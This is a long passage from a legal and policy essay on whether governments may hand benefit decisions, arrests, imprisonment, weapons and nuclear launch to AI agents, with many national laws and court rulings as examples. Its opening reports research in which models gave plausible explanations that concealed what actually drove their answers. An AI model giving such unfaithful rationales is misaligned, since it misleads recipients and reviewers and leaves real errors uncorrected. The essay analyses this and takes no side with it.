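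An agent seems to do best at giving reasons. It can write a clear, specific explanation for every recipient, which is more than many get now. But the explanation may have little to do with what produced the decision. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed this experimentally. After models were given sample multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always (A), they chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. Models have improved a lot since 2023, but Caputo still lists invented rationales among the hard problems.

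A false reason can misdirect an appeal and leave the real error uncorrected. If a recipient's notice lists unreported pay as the reason she lost her benefit, she will focus her appeal on her pay slips. If the agent actually relied on her change of address, she may win the argument about pay without addressing the cause, and the agent may make the same mistake with the next person who moves.

An agency that uses AI to make decisions still formally answers to an elected government, because a minister or governor remains in charge of it. That may not reassure the public. In a British survey experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, even a favorable description of efficient government AI lowered people's sense of control, although it raised their trust in government.

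The objection about discipline remains even as agents improve, unlike objections about error rates. A better agent will make fewer mistakes, but when it makes one, there will still be nobody to discipline except the people around it. The objection matters less if mistakes are rare and the state repairs them quickly.

### Could AI make agencies easier to check?

Caputo argues that AI could improve accountability. Human officials are opaque too. When a claims examiner denies an application, nobody can confirm that her stated reasons were the real ones, and psychological research suggests that she may not know her real reasons either. Courts and legislatures have compensated by demanding more and more paperwork, but experienced officials learn to write it so that it survives review.

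Rerunning a file with one detail changed can test a stated reason as well as expose a skewed pattern. Suppose a notice says a benefit ended because of unreported pay. If a reviewer deletes the payroll record and the agent still ends the benefit, the decision did not depend on that pay. Correcting an agent can also affect more cases than correcting a caseworker. An appeal that reverses one caseworker may not change how she or her colleagues handle later files, but a fix to a central system applies to every later case.

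To make such checks routine, Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system an agency relies on. It would record the system's purpose, training data, measured performance, known weaknesses, every change to it and the officials responsible. A change that significantly altered outcomes would require public notice and an explanation. Courts would apply "deference to audit", presuming that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had met set auditing standards and obtained independent verification. Challengers could still win by proving a specific flaw.

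Robodebt gives this proposal some support. A performance test on a few hundred people with irregular earnings would have exposed the flaw in averaging before the department sent its first letter. But by 2017 the department had evidence of this from critics, complaints and tribunal rulings, and it carried on. A dossier would have made the problem harder to deny, but somebody would still have had to act on it. Caputo partly anticipates this objection by calling the ability to understand government action only a precondition for accountability.

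The presumption in favor of audited systems could also hurt the people with the least information. An audit might correctly find that an agent is right in 98 percent of cases. A recipient in the other 2 percent would have to identify the flaw the auditors missed, with only one letter and no access to the system. The presumption would be safer if it protected the agency's choice of system but never counted against a recipient on the facts of her own case.

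Whether an AI decision leaves a complete trail depends on what the agency keeps. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reports that guidance issued in August 2026 leaves agencies to work out which AI materials they must preserve. To rerun a case, an agency also needs the same version of the model, the same instructions and the data as they stood on the day of the decision. If the vendor has retired the model by the time an appeal is heard, the agency can test only the model that replaced it.

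Caputo's proposal works only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. Otherwise, the dossier becomes another layer of paperwork. Nobody has yet tested this across a government. The condition is plausible for benefit decisions, where auditors can compare thousands of similar cases with fixed criteria, but less so for an agent that handles a few dozen unusual mining permits a year.

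### Is it enough to name an official?

The obvious remedy, putting an official's name on everything the agent does, restores an identifiable decider, someone to discipline, and a link in the chain to elected office, but it can also make the official a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system that she had little power to control. An official who signs for 400,000 decisions, can't change the agent's instructions and never sees the appeal results fits that description. Punishing her would be unfair and wouldn't improve the next decision.

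Naming an official is meaningful only if she has the authority to stop the agent, regular reports on its errors and reversals, and enough staff to investigate them. She also needs a duty to act on what they find, because many senior officials in Robodebt had authority and information but failed to act. She should remain answerable for that duty after she changes jobs. Australia had to amend its law in August 2024 to make clear that it could investigate former agency heads, but it still could not punish them.

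No single person can answer for both the system and every case in it. The Australian Public Service Commission accepted that the head of a department doesn't have to know and manage everything, but held that leaders remain accountable for the work they delegate. A senior official can reasonably answer for whether the agent was fit for use and whether anyone was monitoring it, but she can't explain why a particular person's payments stopped.

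For a $15 late fee, holding the senior official accountable is probably enough, as long as refunds are easy to get. A woman who is about to lose her food money needs a second official who considers her file before the payments stop, gives their own reasons for the decision, and can be disciplined for ignoring the evidence. An official with 400 files a day can't do this, so naming that official on the notice provides no more accountability than naming the senior official.

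## Force, punishment and military command

Police officers, prison guards and soldiers can do much worse than the food-assistance office, which can stop a recipient's payments but can't lock her up, and lawmakers have tended to treat their powers differently. An agency can make delegating most decisions more acceptable by writing better guidance, hiring reviewers or making somebody answerable. Several legal systems hold that these measures are not enough for the use of force, because it matters who performs the act.

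### Arrest and sentencing

Besides its discretion test, Policy Letter 11-01 has a test based on the nature of the function. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy regards functions that involve exercising the sovereign powers of the United States as governmental by nature, and lets agencies reserve them "without regard to the type or level of discretion." Its examples are representing the country in an intergovernmental body, arresting a person, and sentencing a convicted criminal to prison.

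The two tests can lead to different results. Suppose a man on bail wears an ankle tag, and the law requires his arrest if he is away from home for more than an hour after 7 p.m. At 9 p.m. he is still two miles away. Nobody has any choice about whether to arrest him, so under the discretion test a company's guard could do it, but under the nature test only an official may.

If an AI agent monitors the tags and sends a patrol car, an officer still handcuffs the suspect, but she may have only the agent's information and may have to go where it sends her. The policy letter doesn't cover this. It makes most sense to treat the decision to arrest as part of the arrest, because otherwise a police force could pay a company to choose whom to arrest, as long as officers carried out the arrests. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similar view of sentencing in *Loomis*, when it required judges to have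 their own reasons besides the risk score.

The main weakness of the nature test is that it consists of examples. Some commenters asked the office to explain "sovereign", while others thought examples would be clearer than any definition, and the office left the test almost unchanged. The results are uneven. Only an official may make an arrest, but the letter lists prisoner detention as a closely associated function, so a contractor may guard the arrested man for years. One could argue that the police and the judge take away his liberty and the guard only carries out their decision, but that defense works only if guards make no important decisions of their own.

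### Britain's list of exclusions

Britain's *Deregulation and Contracting Out Act 1994* contains a similar idea. A minister can by order let a company exercise a statutory function if an official could already exercise it on the minister's behalf. The company's acts then count legally as the minister's, except in disputes about the contract and in criminal cases. An authorization lasts ten years at most, and the minister can revoke it at any time.

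Section 71 excludes four kinds of function from such orders:

1. exercising the judicial power of a court or tribunal;
2. any function whose exercise, or non-exercise, would "necessarily interfere with or otherwise affect the liberty of any individual";
3. powers to enter, search or seize property;
4. making subordinate legislation, meaning rules that have legal force under an act of Parliament.

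The reference to non-exercise matters because an official can keep a prisoner in his cell just by ignoring his request for release. An AI agent that could only refuse such requests, and had to pass the promising ones to a person, would still affect liberty every time it refused.

The exclusions have exceptions, mostly about money. For example, local authorities may contract out some of their powers to seize property for unpaid local taxes. Section 71 also limits only what ministers can do by order. Parliament had already allowed companies to run prisons under the Criminal Justice Act 1991, and the first one opened in 1992. The British rule therefore mainly requires Parliament to vote specifically on delegating coercion, rather than banning it. Such a requirement would suit AI agents well, because government agencies can otherwise adopt them through a software update without legislators knowing.

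The Act would not let a minister authorize an AI agent directly, because it refers to a "person" and that person's employees. It doesn't settle whether an authorized company could leave the work to its software.

The British list also helps in judging whether the food-assistance agent's claim against a tax refund counts as coercion. The state already holds the refund, so nobody has to enter a home or seize anything. Taking money from somebody's bank account, as happened under Robodebt, is closer to seizure. The refund claim probably belongs with the other decisions about money, where notice and a prompt appeal can provide most of the protection needed.

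### Israel: a prison run for profit

In 2004 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, authorized a single private prison near Beersheba for up to 800 inmates. The company's staff could isolate a prisoner for up to 48 hours, search him by force, inspect him naked, and use firearms to stop an escape. The Knesset kept some powers for the state's prison service, including disciplinary hearings and longer isolation. The building was nearly ready when Israel's Supreme Court struck down the whole law by eight votes to one in *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance* (2009).

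President Dorit Beinisch, who wrote the main opinion, thought it reasonable but unproven to worry that the company would treat prisoners worse. She assumed for the sake of argument that conditions in private and public prisons would be identical, and still concluded that the transfer itself violated the prisoners' rights. A state may take away someone's liberty only for a public purpose, and a company that holds prisoners to make money undermines that justification. The company also violates their dignity by turning them into a means of profit. The court held that these harms outweighed the law's main benefit, which was saving money.

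Much of this reasoning doesn't apply to a government that builds its own AI agent, because such a government earns no profit from prisoners. It would apply if a vendor charged the government per prisoner. Beinisch also relied on what private imprisonment symbolizes in Israeli society, and nobody knows what it would symbolize for an AI agent to lock prisoners in their cells. Some prisoners might find it degrading, while others might prefer it to a hostile guard.

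Other parts of the judgment apply better to AI agents. Justice Ayala Procaccia reasoned that the moral authority to imprison depends on its being exercised by organs of the state, which represent the people, and that reasoning doesn't depend on profit. When the company argued that it was merely assisting the state, Beinisch replied that running a prison requires quick decisions in unexpected situations, and that supervisors can examine those decisions only afterwards. The same is true of an AI agent that runs a cell block overnight.

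Justice Edmond Levy dissented. He thought the state had exchanged its direct powers for supervisory ones, and that the court should have waited to see how the prison worked. Waiting to see is an appealing approach to a new technology, although the first prisoners would bear the risks of the experiment.

*Constitutional limits to privatization* (2010) defends the result but argues that the court should have relied on a ban on privatizing "core" governmental powers instead of on human rights. That would have avoided the awkward claim that two prisoners in identical cells suffer different rights violations. But such a ban would be less useful against a government's own AI agent, because installing one doesn't privatize anything.

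### France: deciding, guarding and driving

France has a similar ban. Under Article 12 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen, which is part of French constitutional law, a "public force" exists for the benefit of all, not of those entrusted with it. The Constitutional Council held in *Decision no. 2021-940 QPC of 15 October 2021* that the state therefore may not delegate general police powers to private parties. It called this a principle inherent in France's constitutional identity, the first it had recognized, so the ban applies even to French laws that implement EU rules.

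French law requires airlines to fly back passengers whom the border police have refused to admit. Air France was fined twice after it let two such people board and the captain removed them because they would not cooperate. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2021-940 QPC du 15 octobre 2021* (2021), the official commentary on the case, describes the airline's objection that the law forced it to do police work. The Council upheld the law because the border police alone decide who must leave, and the airline only has to carry them, with no duty to guard or restrain anyone.

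Earlier decisions cited in the commentary show which tasks the state may give to private companies. In 2003 the Council let private companies drive vans carrying detained migrants, because state officers would still guard the passengers. In 2011 it struck down a provision that would have let private operators run street cameras and watch the footage for public authorities, because general street surveillance is police work. In 2018 it allowed private guards to help search people entering security zones, provided that police officers kept them under continuous and effective control.

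Under these distinctions, an AI agent could drive the van while officers guard the people in it. The condition of continuous control is harder to satisfy. One officer can watch two private guards search bags, but she can't keep up with an agent that compares 3,000 faces an hour with a list of suspects and sends the matches to colleagues at the gates.

As written, however, the ban covers only private parties. A police force that runs its own agent is not delegating to a private party, so the French cases offer a good way to divide up the work but little direct protection against a state that automates its own police.

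### India: police without enough training

The Supreme Court of India has ruled on a delegation to individuals rather than to a company. The state of Chhattisgarh, which was fighting Maoist rebels, appointed thousands of young villagers as "special police officers". Most came from tribal communities and had little schooling. The state gave them guns, about two months of training and 3,000 rupees a month.

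In *Nandini Sundar v. State of Chhattisgarh* (2011), the court ordered the state to stop using them against the rebels and to take back the guns. It held that the program violated the rights to equality and to life, both of the recruits, whom the state had put in great danger, and of the people they policed. It also held that a state can't meet its duty to provide security through temporary forces under varying degrees of control, and that it needs a permanent, properly trained force completely under its command.

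*Nandini Sundar* is relevant to AI agents that a government runs itself, because it shows that official status isn't enough. The special police officers had been appointed under a police statute, but the court still asked whether the state had trained them and could control them. A government could ask the builders of a police agent the same questions. A good agent might be better trained and easier to control than an armed teenager, and using it would remove the danger to recruits. The case therefore supports strict standards for whoever uses force, and perhaps a long delay before any machine meets them, but not a permanent ban on machines.

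The ruling also had a limited effect on the recruits' role. Within months, the state legislature passed a law creating an auxiliary armed police force that could absorb them.

### Germany: nurses who lock a door

Germany's constitution comes closest to reserving force for civil servants. Article 33(4) of the Basic Law assigns the regular exercise of sovereign authority, as a rule, to these officials, who owe the state special duties of service and loyalty. Yet the Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 January 2012*, allowed employees of a private company to lock up a patient by force.

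The patient was in one of the state of Hesse's forensic psychiatric hospitals, which hold and treat offenders. When he had an aggressive outburst in April 2008, nurses forced him into seclusion and told the doctor on duty afterwards. A year earlier, Hesse had turned these hospitals into nonprofit companies. The patient argued that only civil servants could lawfully have forced him into seclusion.

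The court agreed that Article 33(4) applies to private operators, since a state could otherwise escape it by setting up a company. But the words "as a rule" permit exceptions. The court's summary, *Decision regarding the privatisation of institutions for the execution of measures* (2012), explains that saving money alone can't justify an exception. Hesse's better reason was to keep the forensic hospitals linked to the state's other psychiatric hospitals so that they could share training and recruit staff more easily.

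The details of the arrangement mattered. A public welfare agency owned the companies entirely, so nobody was running them for profit. The head of each hospital and the other senior doctors remained the agency's employees, and only they could make discretionary decisions that restricted patients' rights. In an emergency, a nurse could order seclusion provisionally but had to inform the head without delay. The court thought this left nurses little discretion, if any.

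A cautious government might give an AI agent much the same role. The agent could lock a door if a patient attacked someone, and immediately alert a doctor who could open it. The German ruling suggests that the state can give someone outside the civil service a power to use force if the power is narrow and brief, and an appointed official controls it.

But the court also traced the nurses' authority through a chain of people. The public agency appointed the head of the hospital, who had a say in hiring the staff. An AI agent can follow the head's instructions, but nobody appoints it in this sense. Because the court asked whether democratic control was sufficient overall, a German government might argue that very detailed instructions make up for the missing appointment. No known ruling addresses that argument, and the phrase "as a rule" would make the argument hard to extend from one locked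 door to a whole prison.

### Dorfman and Harel: who is punishing?

The Israeli judges felt that identical treatment could still be worse in private hands, and two legal philosophers, Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel, have tried to explain why. Their argument in *The Case against Privatization* (2013) runs roughly as follows:

1. Punishment is more than suffering that follows a crime. It expresses the political community's condemnation, so only the state can punish.
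2. Someone acts for the state only by deferring to its judgment about what to do, and setting aside their own view of what would be best.
3. This deference requires a shared practice in which politicians and officials work out what the public interest demands, and politicians can step in at any time.
4. Contractors are outside that practice. They owe the state what the contract requires, and fill the gaps with their own judgment.
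5. So what a contractor inflicts on a prisoner is not the state's punishment, even if the contractor does it well.

The first premise is attractive. If a victim's brother locks the offender in a cellar for as long as the judge would have ordered, the brother has committed a crime, and the state hasn't punished the offender.

The fourth is the weakest. A guard in a public prison may never meet a politician, and she too works under a contract, as Volokh has pointed out in criticizing such distinctions. A company's guard may follow the same manual and answer to a government monitor on site. Dorfman and Harel can reply that the practice matters, not the job title, but then a well-integrated contractor might qualify as an official and a badly supervised public guard might not.

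### Cordelli: who is ruling?

The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli reaches a broader conclusion in *The Privatized State* (2020). Her argument concerns government in general, including welfare offices, and it starts from freedom:

1. People are free only if others can't impose their private will on them. The state is justified because, without one, everybody's rights would depend on somebody's private judgment.
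2. Laws leave gaps, so the people who apply them partly make the rules that others live under.
3. Making such rules is compatible with freedom only if it is done in everyone's name, under a valid democratic mandate and by people acting within a public office.
4. Private organizations, including charities, act on purposes of their own. A democracy also can't validly hand over so much power that it loses the ability to govern itself.
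5. So heavy privatization subjects citizens to private wills again, which is the condition that the state was supposed to end.

Cordelli's argument doesn't depend on what punishment means, so it can explain what is wrong with a private welfare office as well as a private prison. But it makes the wrong a matter of degree. One contractor with a small role doesn't stop a people from governing itself, and the argument doesn't identify the point at which contracting would.

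### An agent more obedient than a guard

Both arguments are objections to delegates who put their own judgment or purposes first. Suppose a prison uses an AI agent to decide which prisoners go into isolation. The agent applies the rules exactly, adopts the minister's changes within the hour, and never loses its temper. By the standard of deference, it seems to be a better public servant than a guard or a contractor.

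Dorfman and Harel could answer that deferring is more than complying. A guard who defers could have acted on her own opinion but chose to act on the public's, whereas an AI agent has no opinion to set aside. The agent would then be an instrument, like the lock on the door, and the prisoner would be punished only if an official was using it to punish him. If the governor considers each case, the governor is that official. If nobody considers each case, nobody has condemned the prisoner, and the first premise implies that he is suffering without being punished.

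This answer is slightly too broad. Many places fine drivers using speed cameras and a fixed scale of penalties, with very little human thought about the individual driver, yet few of those drivers doubt that the state has fined them. Perhaps the legislature expresses all the condemnation needed when it sets the scale. That is plausible for speeding fines, which depend on matching a recorded speed to the scale, but much less plausible for isolation, where someone has to judge whether the prisoner started the fight.

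Cordelli's argument has a different difficulty, because an agent that by assumption has no private purpose can't impose one when the rules don't settle a case. Its choice still isn't the public's, though. A prisoner sent to isolation by a coin toss hasn't been subjected to anyone's private will, but he would have good reason to complain that his fellow citizens had not decided his case. A legislature could answer part of this complaint by authorizing the agent by statute. Cordelli's fourth premise would still count against giving one agent an entire prison system, since officials might soon be unable to run the prisons without it.

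Perfect obedience also creates a danger that neither argument was meant to address. Governments have always needed many people's cooperation to use force, and some of those people refuse. A guard may decline to beat a prisoner, and soldiers have a legal duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders. Replacing them with agents that always obey would remove this check on whoever gives the orders. Developers could train the agents to reject unlawful orders, but the agents would then be judging for themselves when to obey, and the state would lose the perfect obedience that made them attractive. Human officials pose the same dilemma, but a court can question a soldier who refused an order, or who should have, and punish him if he was wrong.

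This seems to me​an especially strong reason to keep people involved in force, and it gets stronger as agents become more reliable.

### What if the agent hurts fewer people?

A critic could reply that the number of people who get hurt matters more than any of this. If a city's police wrongly arrest 200 people a year, and an AI agent that chose whom to arrest would cut that to 50, then 150 people a year would avoid a night in a cell. It would be hard to tell them that they should have been jailed so that the right kind of decision-maker could choose whom to arrest.

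The Supreme Court of Israel mostly avoided this problem, because it assumed equal treatment and weighed the prisoners' rights against savings. Procaccia came closer to addressing it, because she thought the law's main purpose was to relieve overcrowding and improve services for inmates, but still held that protecting their core rights came first. Reducing wrongful detention is a different benefit from improving services, though, and her opinion doesn't show that those rights would outweigh any reduction in wrongful detention, however large.

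Engin and colleagues would keep a human answerable however accurate the agent is, but that isn't an argument for tolerating wrongful arrests.

Often the city could avoid this choice by letting the agent object to arrests but not order them. Before an arrest, an officer would send the evidence to the agent, which might flag that the suspect's name matches but his birth date doesn't. If the agent caught 120 of the 200 mistakes and officers acted on its objections, the city would get most of the benefit, and an official would still make every arrest. Officers might come to treat the lack of an objection as approval, so the city would need to check that they kept looking for mistakes themselves.

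This doesn't work when there is no time to consult anyone, or when people reliably make the agent's advice worse. If an agent could prevent many deaths that no arrangement with a human decision-maker could, the philosophical arguments would not, on their own, justify accepting those deaths. They do support a strong presumption against delegating force, so a government that wants to delegate it bears the burden of proof.

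### Command and combat

The problem of time is most severe in war. Besides military command and combat, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy reserves three kinds of security work for government employees: directly supporting combat as part of a larger force, guarding places where the work could well become combat, and reinforcing others who are already fighting. Contractors may still defend themselves and others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

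This guidance to civilian agencies is about contractors. It doesn't restrict weapons, and no one can enforce it in court. A mine is a tool rather than a contractor, and lawyers attribute its explosion to the people who laid it. Treating a weapon as a tool is convincing when its task is narrow, but less so for an AI agent that spends a week choosing targets across a city.

People can have little real control over a system even when its task is narrow. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British aircraft and a US Navy aircraft, killing three airmen. The system had wrongly identified friendly planes as threats, and crews had seconds to decide whether to trust it. But requiring careful human approval for every shot would also lead to deaths, because a real missile can kill everyone a crew is defending if the crew waits too long.

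Treaty law provides a stronger basis for keeping military command with people. The Hague Regulations of 1907, which bind the United States, require militias to be commanded by "a person responsible for his subordinates" and assume the same of regular armies. An AI agent could plan an operation or draft the orders, but it couldn't be the responsible person because no court-martial could try it for what its subordinates did.

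### What American policy requires of autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Department of Defense policy, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

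Under the directive, a commander may exercise the necessary judgment in advance, by deciding where to send the weapon, for how long and against what. Nobody has to approve each target, although people often describe the directive as requiring a human in the loop. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some defensive systems from these reviews, including ones that protect ships and bases from attacks too fast for people to handle, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

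The directive binds the department's own staff, but the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Statutes require the department to report changes to the directive and approvals of lethal autonomous weapons, while the standard of human judgment itself is only policy. In the department's dispute with Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons, the obstacle was the company's terms of use.

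### Nuclear launch

Congress has gone a little further on nuclear weapons. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, it declared a US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The declaration carries no penalty and does not expressly ban anything. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred federal money for any system that let AI launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it that year.

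Other commitments are weaker in law. The Biden administration promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment is a treaty or a statute, and a later president can depart from either.

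The promise about *informing* the president may matter most. If an AI agent reports that 200 missiles are on their way and recommends a response, a president with ten minutes to decide has little more independence than the official with 72 seconds for each benefit file. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. One lucky judgment doesn't prove that people are generally better at this than machines. But launching nuclear weapons is still the clearest candidate for a decision that a state should never delegate, because no number of trials could establish an acceptable error rate for a decision that might kill hundreds of millions of people, and nobody could appeal it afterwards.

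### The decision in Geneva

No international treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026 to begin developing rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

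The decision commits governments to drafting but doesn't restrict any weapon. The existing laws of war still apply. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants and may not launch attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Those rules limit whom armed forces may attack, but they don't expressly require a person to choose each target.

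## Laws that already say what a machine may decide

Some countries' laws on ordinary administration settle which decisions a machine may make, which the laws of war don't. They provide a test of the comparison with outsourcing. If lawmakers thinking about machines reserved for people much the same decisions that others had kept from contractors, the criteria probably reflect more than distrust of private companies. The test is imperfect because both groups worked within similar legal traditions and may have agreed partly out of habit. Most of them also wrote before AI agents existed.

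### Germany: no discretion and no margin of judgment

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since January 2017, lets a machine issue an official decision with no human involvement on two conditions. According to the text in lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, a legal provision must permit it, and the decision must involve neither discretion nor a "margin of judgment" (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). Discretion covers decisions such as the hardship waiver. A margin of judgment is freedom in applying a vague standard where courts accept that officials are better placed than judges to apply it, as when examiners grade an essay.

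Section 35a is stricter than Policy Letter 11-01, which lets contractors exercise discretion if guidance limits it and officials oversee it. But section 35a does not cover some hard cases. German courts usually treat a vague term as having one correct meaning, and fully review the office's reading of it. "Good cause" for a late benefit claim would normally be such a term, so the section would not stop a machine from deciding it, even in cases where caseworkers disagree.

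Tax and social benefits have separate rules, which allow full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the case. A German taxpayer can supply a reason by filling in a free-text field on the tax return, an unusually easy way to bring in an official before the decision rather than after it.

A deregulation act of July 2026 (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern*, 2026) amended other parts of the Administrative Procedure Act but not section 35a. Federal lawmakers are considering a bill on AI in migration administration. Experts' views at a hearing on November 23 ranged from clear approval to complete rejection, according to the Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zu KI in der Migrationsverwaltung umstritten* (2026).

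The German states have their own procedure acts, and Bavaria has dropped the limit. Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that its parliament passed a law allowing AI, in principle, to make discretionary decisions across the whole administration. The minister responsible, Florian Herrmann, named subsidies, public procurement, the licensing of markets and simple building permits as sensible places to start. He argued that AI would base decisions on broader knowledge, and that courts also overturn decisions made by officials. Johannes Becher of the Greens called the law a "blank check" and wanted people to decide cases that call for experience and tact. Horst Arnold, a Social Democrat, predicted a flood of lawsuits.

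Herrmann's point about fallible officials answers an objection about accuracy, but not the objection from *Meroni* that someone other than the chosen decision-maker now decides. Here, though, a legislature has at least approved the change openly.

Austria has moved in the same direction. Until this year, a person had to approve every official decision there. On September 23, 2026, the lower house voted to let authorities issue written decisions automatically, using either fixed rules or AI (Cornelißen, 2026, *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*). The upper house's consent was expected to be a formality. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalization, gave the modest examples of fee notices and general subsidies, but the explanatory notes to the draft, published by Parlament Österreich, also covered the act on administrative penalties. Someone who receives an automated decision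 can object within two weeks to have a person review it. In *KI-Bescheide in Österreich*, a critical commentary, the AI consultant Januschewsky (2026) calls this "human on request".

### Finland: one rule for companies and another for machines

Finland has both kinds of limit in force side by side, which makes it the best place to compare them.

Section 124 of Finland's Constitution governs outsourcing. Parliament may give a public administrative task to someone other than a public authority only by statute, and only if this is necessary to perform the task appropriately and doesn't endanger basic rights, legal remedies or good administration. A task that involves "significant" use of public power must stay with the authorities. The bill that led to the Constitution gave the example of using force on one's own judgment or interfering with someone's basic rights in another serious way. The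 Finnish rule therefore combines discretion, coercion and the effect on third parties, which American law treats as separate criteria.

Section 124 does not cover an authority's own computers, because an authority that installs software has not given the task to anyone else. American contracting rules have the same gap. Finnish authorities had been automating decisions for years without a clear legal basis. TemaNord (2024), a Nordic report with a chapter on Finland by Sofia Heikkonen, Ida Koivisto and Riikka Koulu, notes that the debate about a statute began partly because the Chancellor of Justice, who oversees the legality of government action, had scrutinized the social insurance institution. Parliament passed a statute in February 2023, and it took effect on May 1.

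The new rules are in chapter 8b of the Administrative Procedure Act, whose 2023 version appears in Finlex's *434/2003* (2003). An authority may let a machine conclude a case without a person checking the result if it meets four main conditions:

1. Nothing in the case requires individual consideration, or a person has already assessed whatever does.
2. The machine applies processing rules that people drew up in advance from the applicable law.
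3. The person concerned can ask the authority, free of charge, to correct the decision in every respect, and a machine may not decide that request.
4. The decision states that it was automated, and where to find the authority's published decision to deploy the system.

The third condition does not apply if the machine grants a request and nobody else is a party to the matter. The requirement that nobody else be a party matters because a favorable decision can hurt others. For example, a permit to fell trees, the subject of the Estonian Supreme Court's first ruling on automated decisions, benefits the forest's owner but may harm the neighbors.

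The Finnish law gives more sensible results than section 35a when applied to the benefits office with three rules. A machine could compare a claimant's income with the fixed limit, but it could not decide whether a late claimant had good cause, because that requires individual consideration, whatever the courts call it. A caseworker could decide that point, and the machine could then calculate the payment and issue the decision.

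It also works fairly well for the disputed payroll record. Chapter 8b applies alongside the Act's other duties, including the general duty to hear people before deciding against them. Suppose the machine finds a gap in a recipient's income and sends her a question about it. If she answers that the wages belong to another woman with the same name, somebody has to weigh her answer, and the case probably needs individual consideration from then on. If she doesn't answer, the machine may be able to finish the case on its own.

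An AI agent that chose its own steps would fail the second condition. The TemaNord chapter explains that lawmakers deliberately limited the reform to rule-based systems, excluding AI that learns from data. The transport agency, Traficom, says it does not use learning AI to make automated decisions. An agent could still help officials. The patent and registration office, PRH, distinguishes its automated decisions from cases in which a system only prepares a draft that an officer checks and finalizes.

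### Do the two Finnish rules have the same reasons?

They overlap, because both protect legal remedies and good administration. According to the TemaNord chapter, the debate over the 2023 law centred on discretion, transparency and the personal accountability of civil servants. Accountability was the most awkward of these in Finland, because its Constitution makes officials responsible for the lawfulness of their actions and lets anyone they wrong ask for their punishment. Since a program can't stand trial, the law mainly moves the human decision earlier, to the people who write the processing rules and approve the system. It also drops the usual duty to name an official whom the recipient can contact about the decision.

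The main difference is that section 124's limit depends on how serious the power is, while chapter 8b's depends on whether a case needs judgment, so the two can give different results. Suppose a town has €200 to give to one of two chess clubs. Choosing between them takes judgment, so a machine may not do it, but the stakes are so low that Parliament could let a private association choose. Now suppose a benefit must end when the recipient turns 18. A machine may issue that decision because it takes no judgment, even though losing the money may be very serious for her. Whether a company could issue it would depend on whether the power counted as significant.

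Asylum claims fail both tests. IEU Monitoring reports that when the government proposed automating some immigration decisions in 2022, it excluded asylum claims because they need individual examination. Asylum decisions are also among the most serious that officials make.

The rules apply together in the case of Varma, a private insurer that administers pensions required by law and so must follow the Administrative Procedure Act in its public work. Varma's *Automated decision-making* lists old-age pensions, partial old-age pensions and certain insurance matters for the self-employed as automated decisions. A company's machine therefore determines some Finns' retirement income, but the entitlement follows from recorded earnings and fixed formulas. The list does not include disability pensions, which require someone to judge how far an illness limits a person's work.

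Finnish law therefore supports only part of the argument from outsourcing to AI. Lawmakers did think machines needed a limit of their own, and both this limit and the outsourcing rule consider discretion. But they did not copy the list of powers that companies may not hold, and they allowed machines to make some very serious decisions but not some trivial ones.

### France: algorithms that change their own rules

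France's Constitutional Council reviewed a new data protection law in decision 2018-765 DC of June 12, 2018. The law allowed authorities to base individual decisions entirely on an algorithm. Senators who opposed the law argued that authorities using self-learning algorithms would be giving up their power to make rules.

The Council upheld the law because it let authorities apply only rules and criteria that they had set in advance, so they gave up no power. This reasoning is close to that in *Meroni*. The Council also relied on several safeguards. The authority must tell people that it used an algorithm, and explain the algorithm's main features on request. If a protected secret prevents it from explaining them, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. It also may not use sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, or rely on an algorithm alone to decide appeals made to it.

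The Council itself added that an authority must control its system well enough to explain to each person, in detail and in terms they can understand, how the system handled their case. The authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

This appears to bar AI agents, but a government lawyer could argue that many of them run on a model whose internal numbers stay fixed after training, and that such a model revises nothing. The argument is weaker if the agent keeps notes on past files and uses them in later ones, because the hundredth claimant may then face a different rule from the first. Even with a fixed model, the duty to explain remains, and is harder to meet. An authority can publish the instructions it gave its agent, but it usually can't explain in detail why the agent treated one pay slip as reliable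 and another as doubtful.

### The GDPR and Britain's relaxation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right depends on how the decision affects the person, and the article doesn't mention discretion. This focus on effects makes it the closest of these laws to the American concern about binding third parties.

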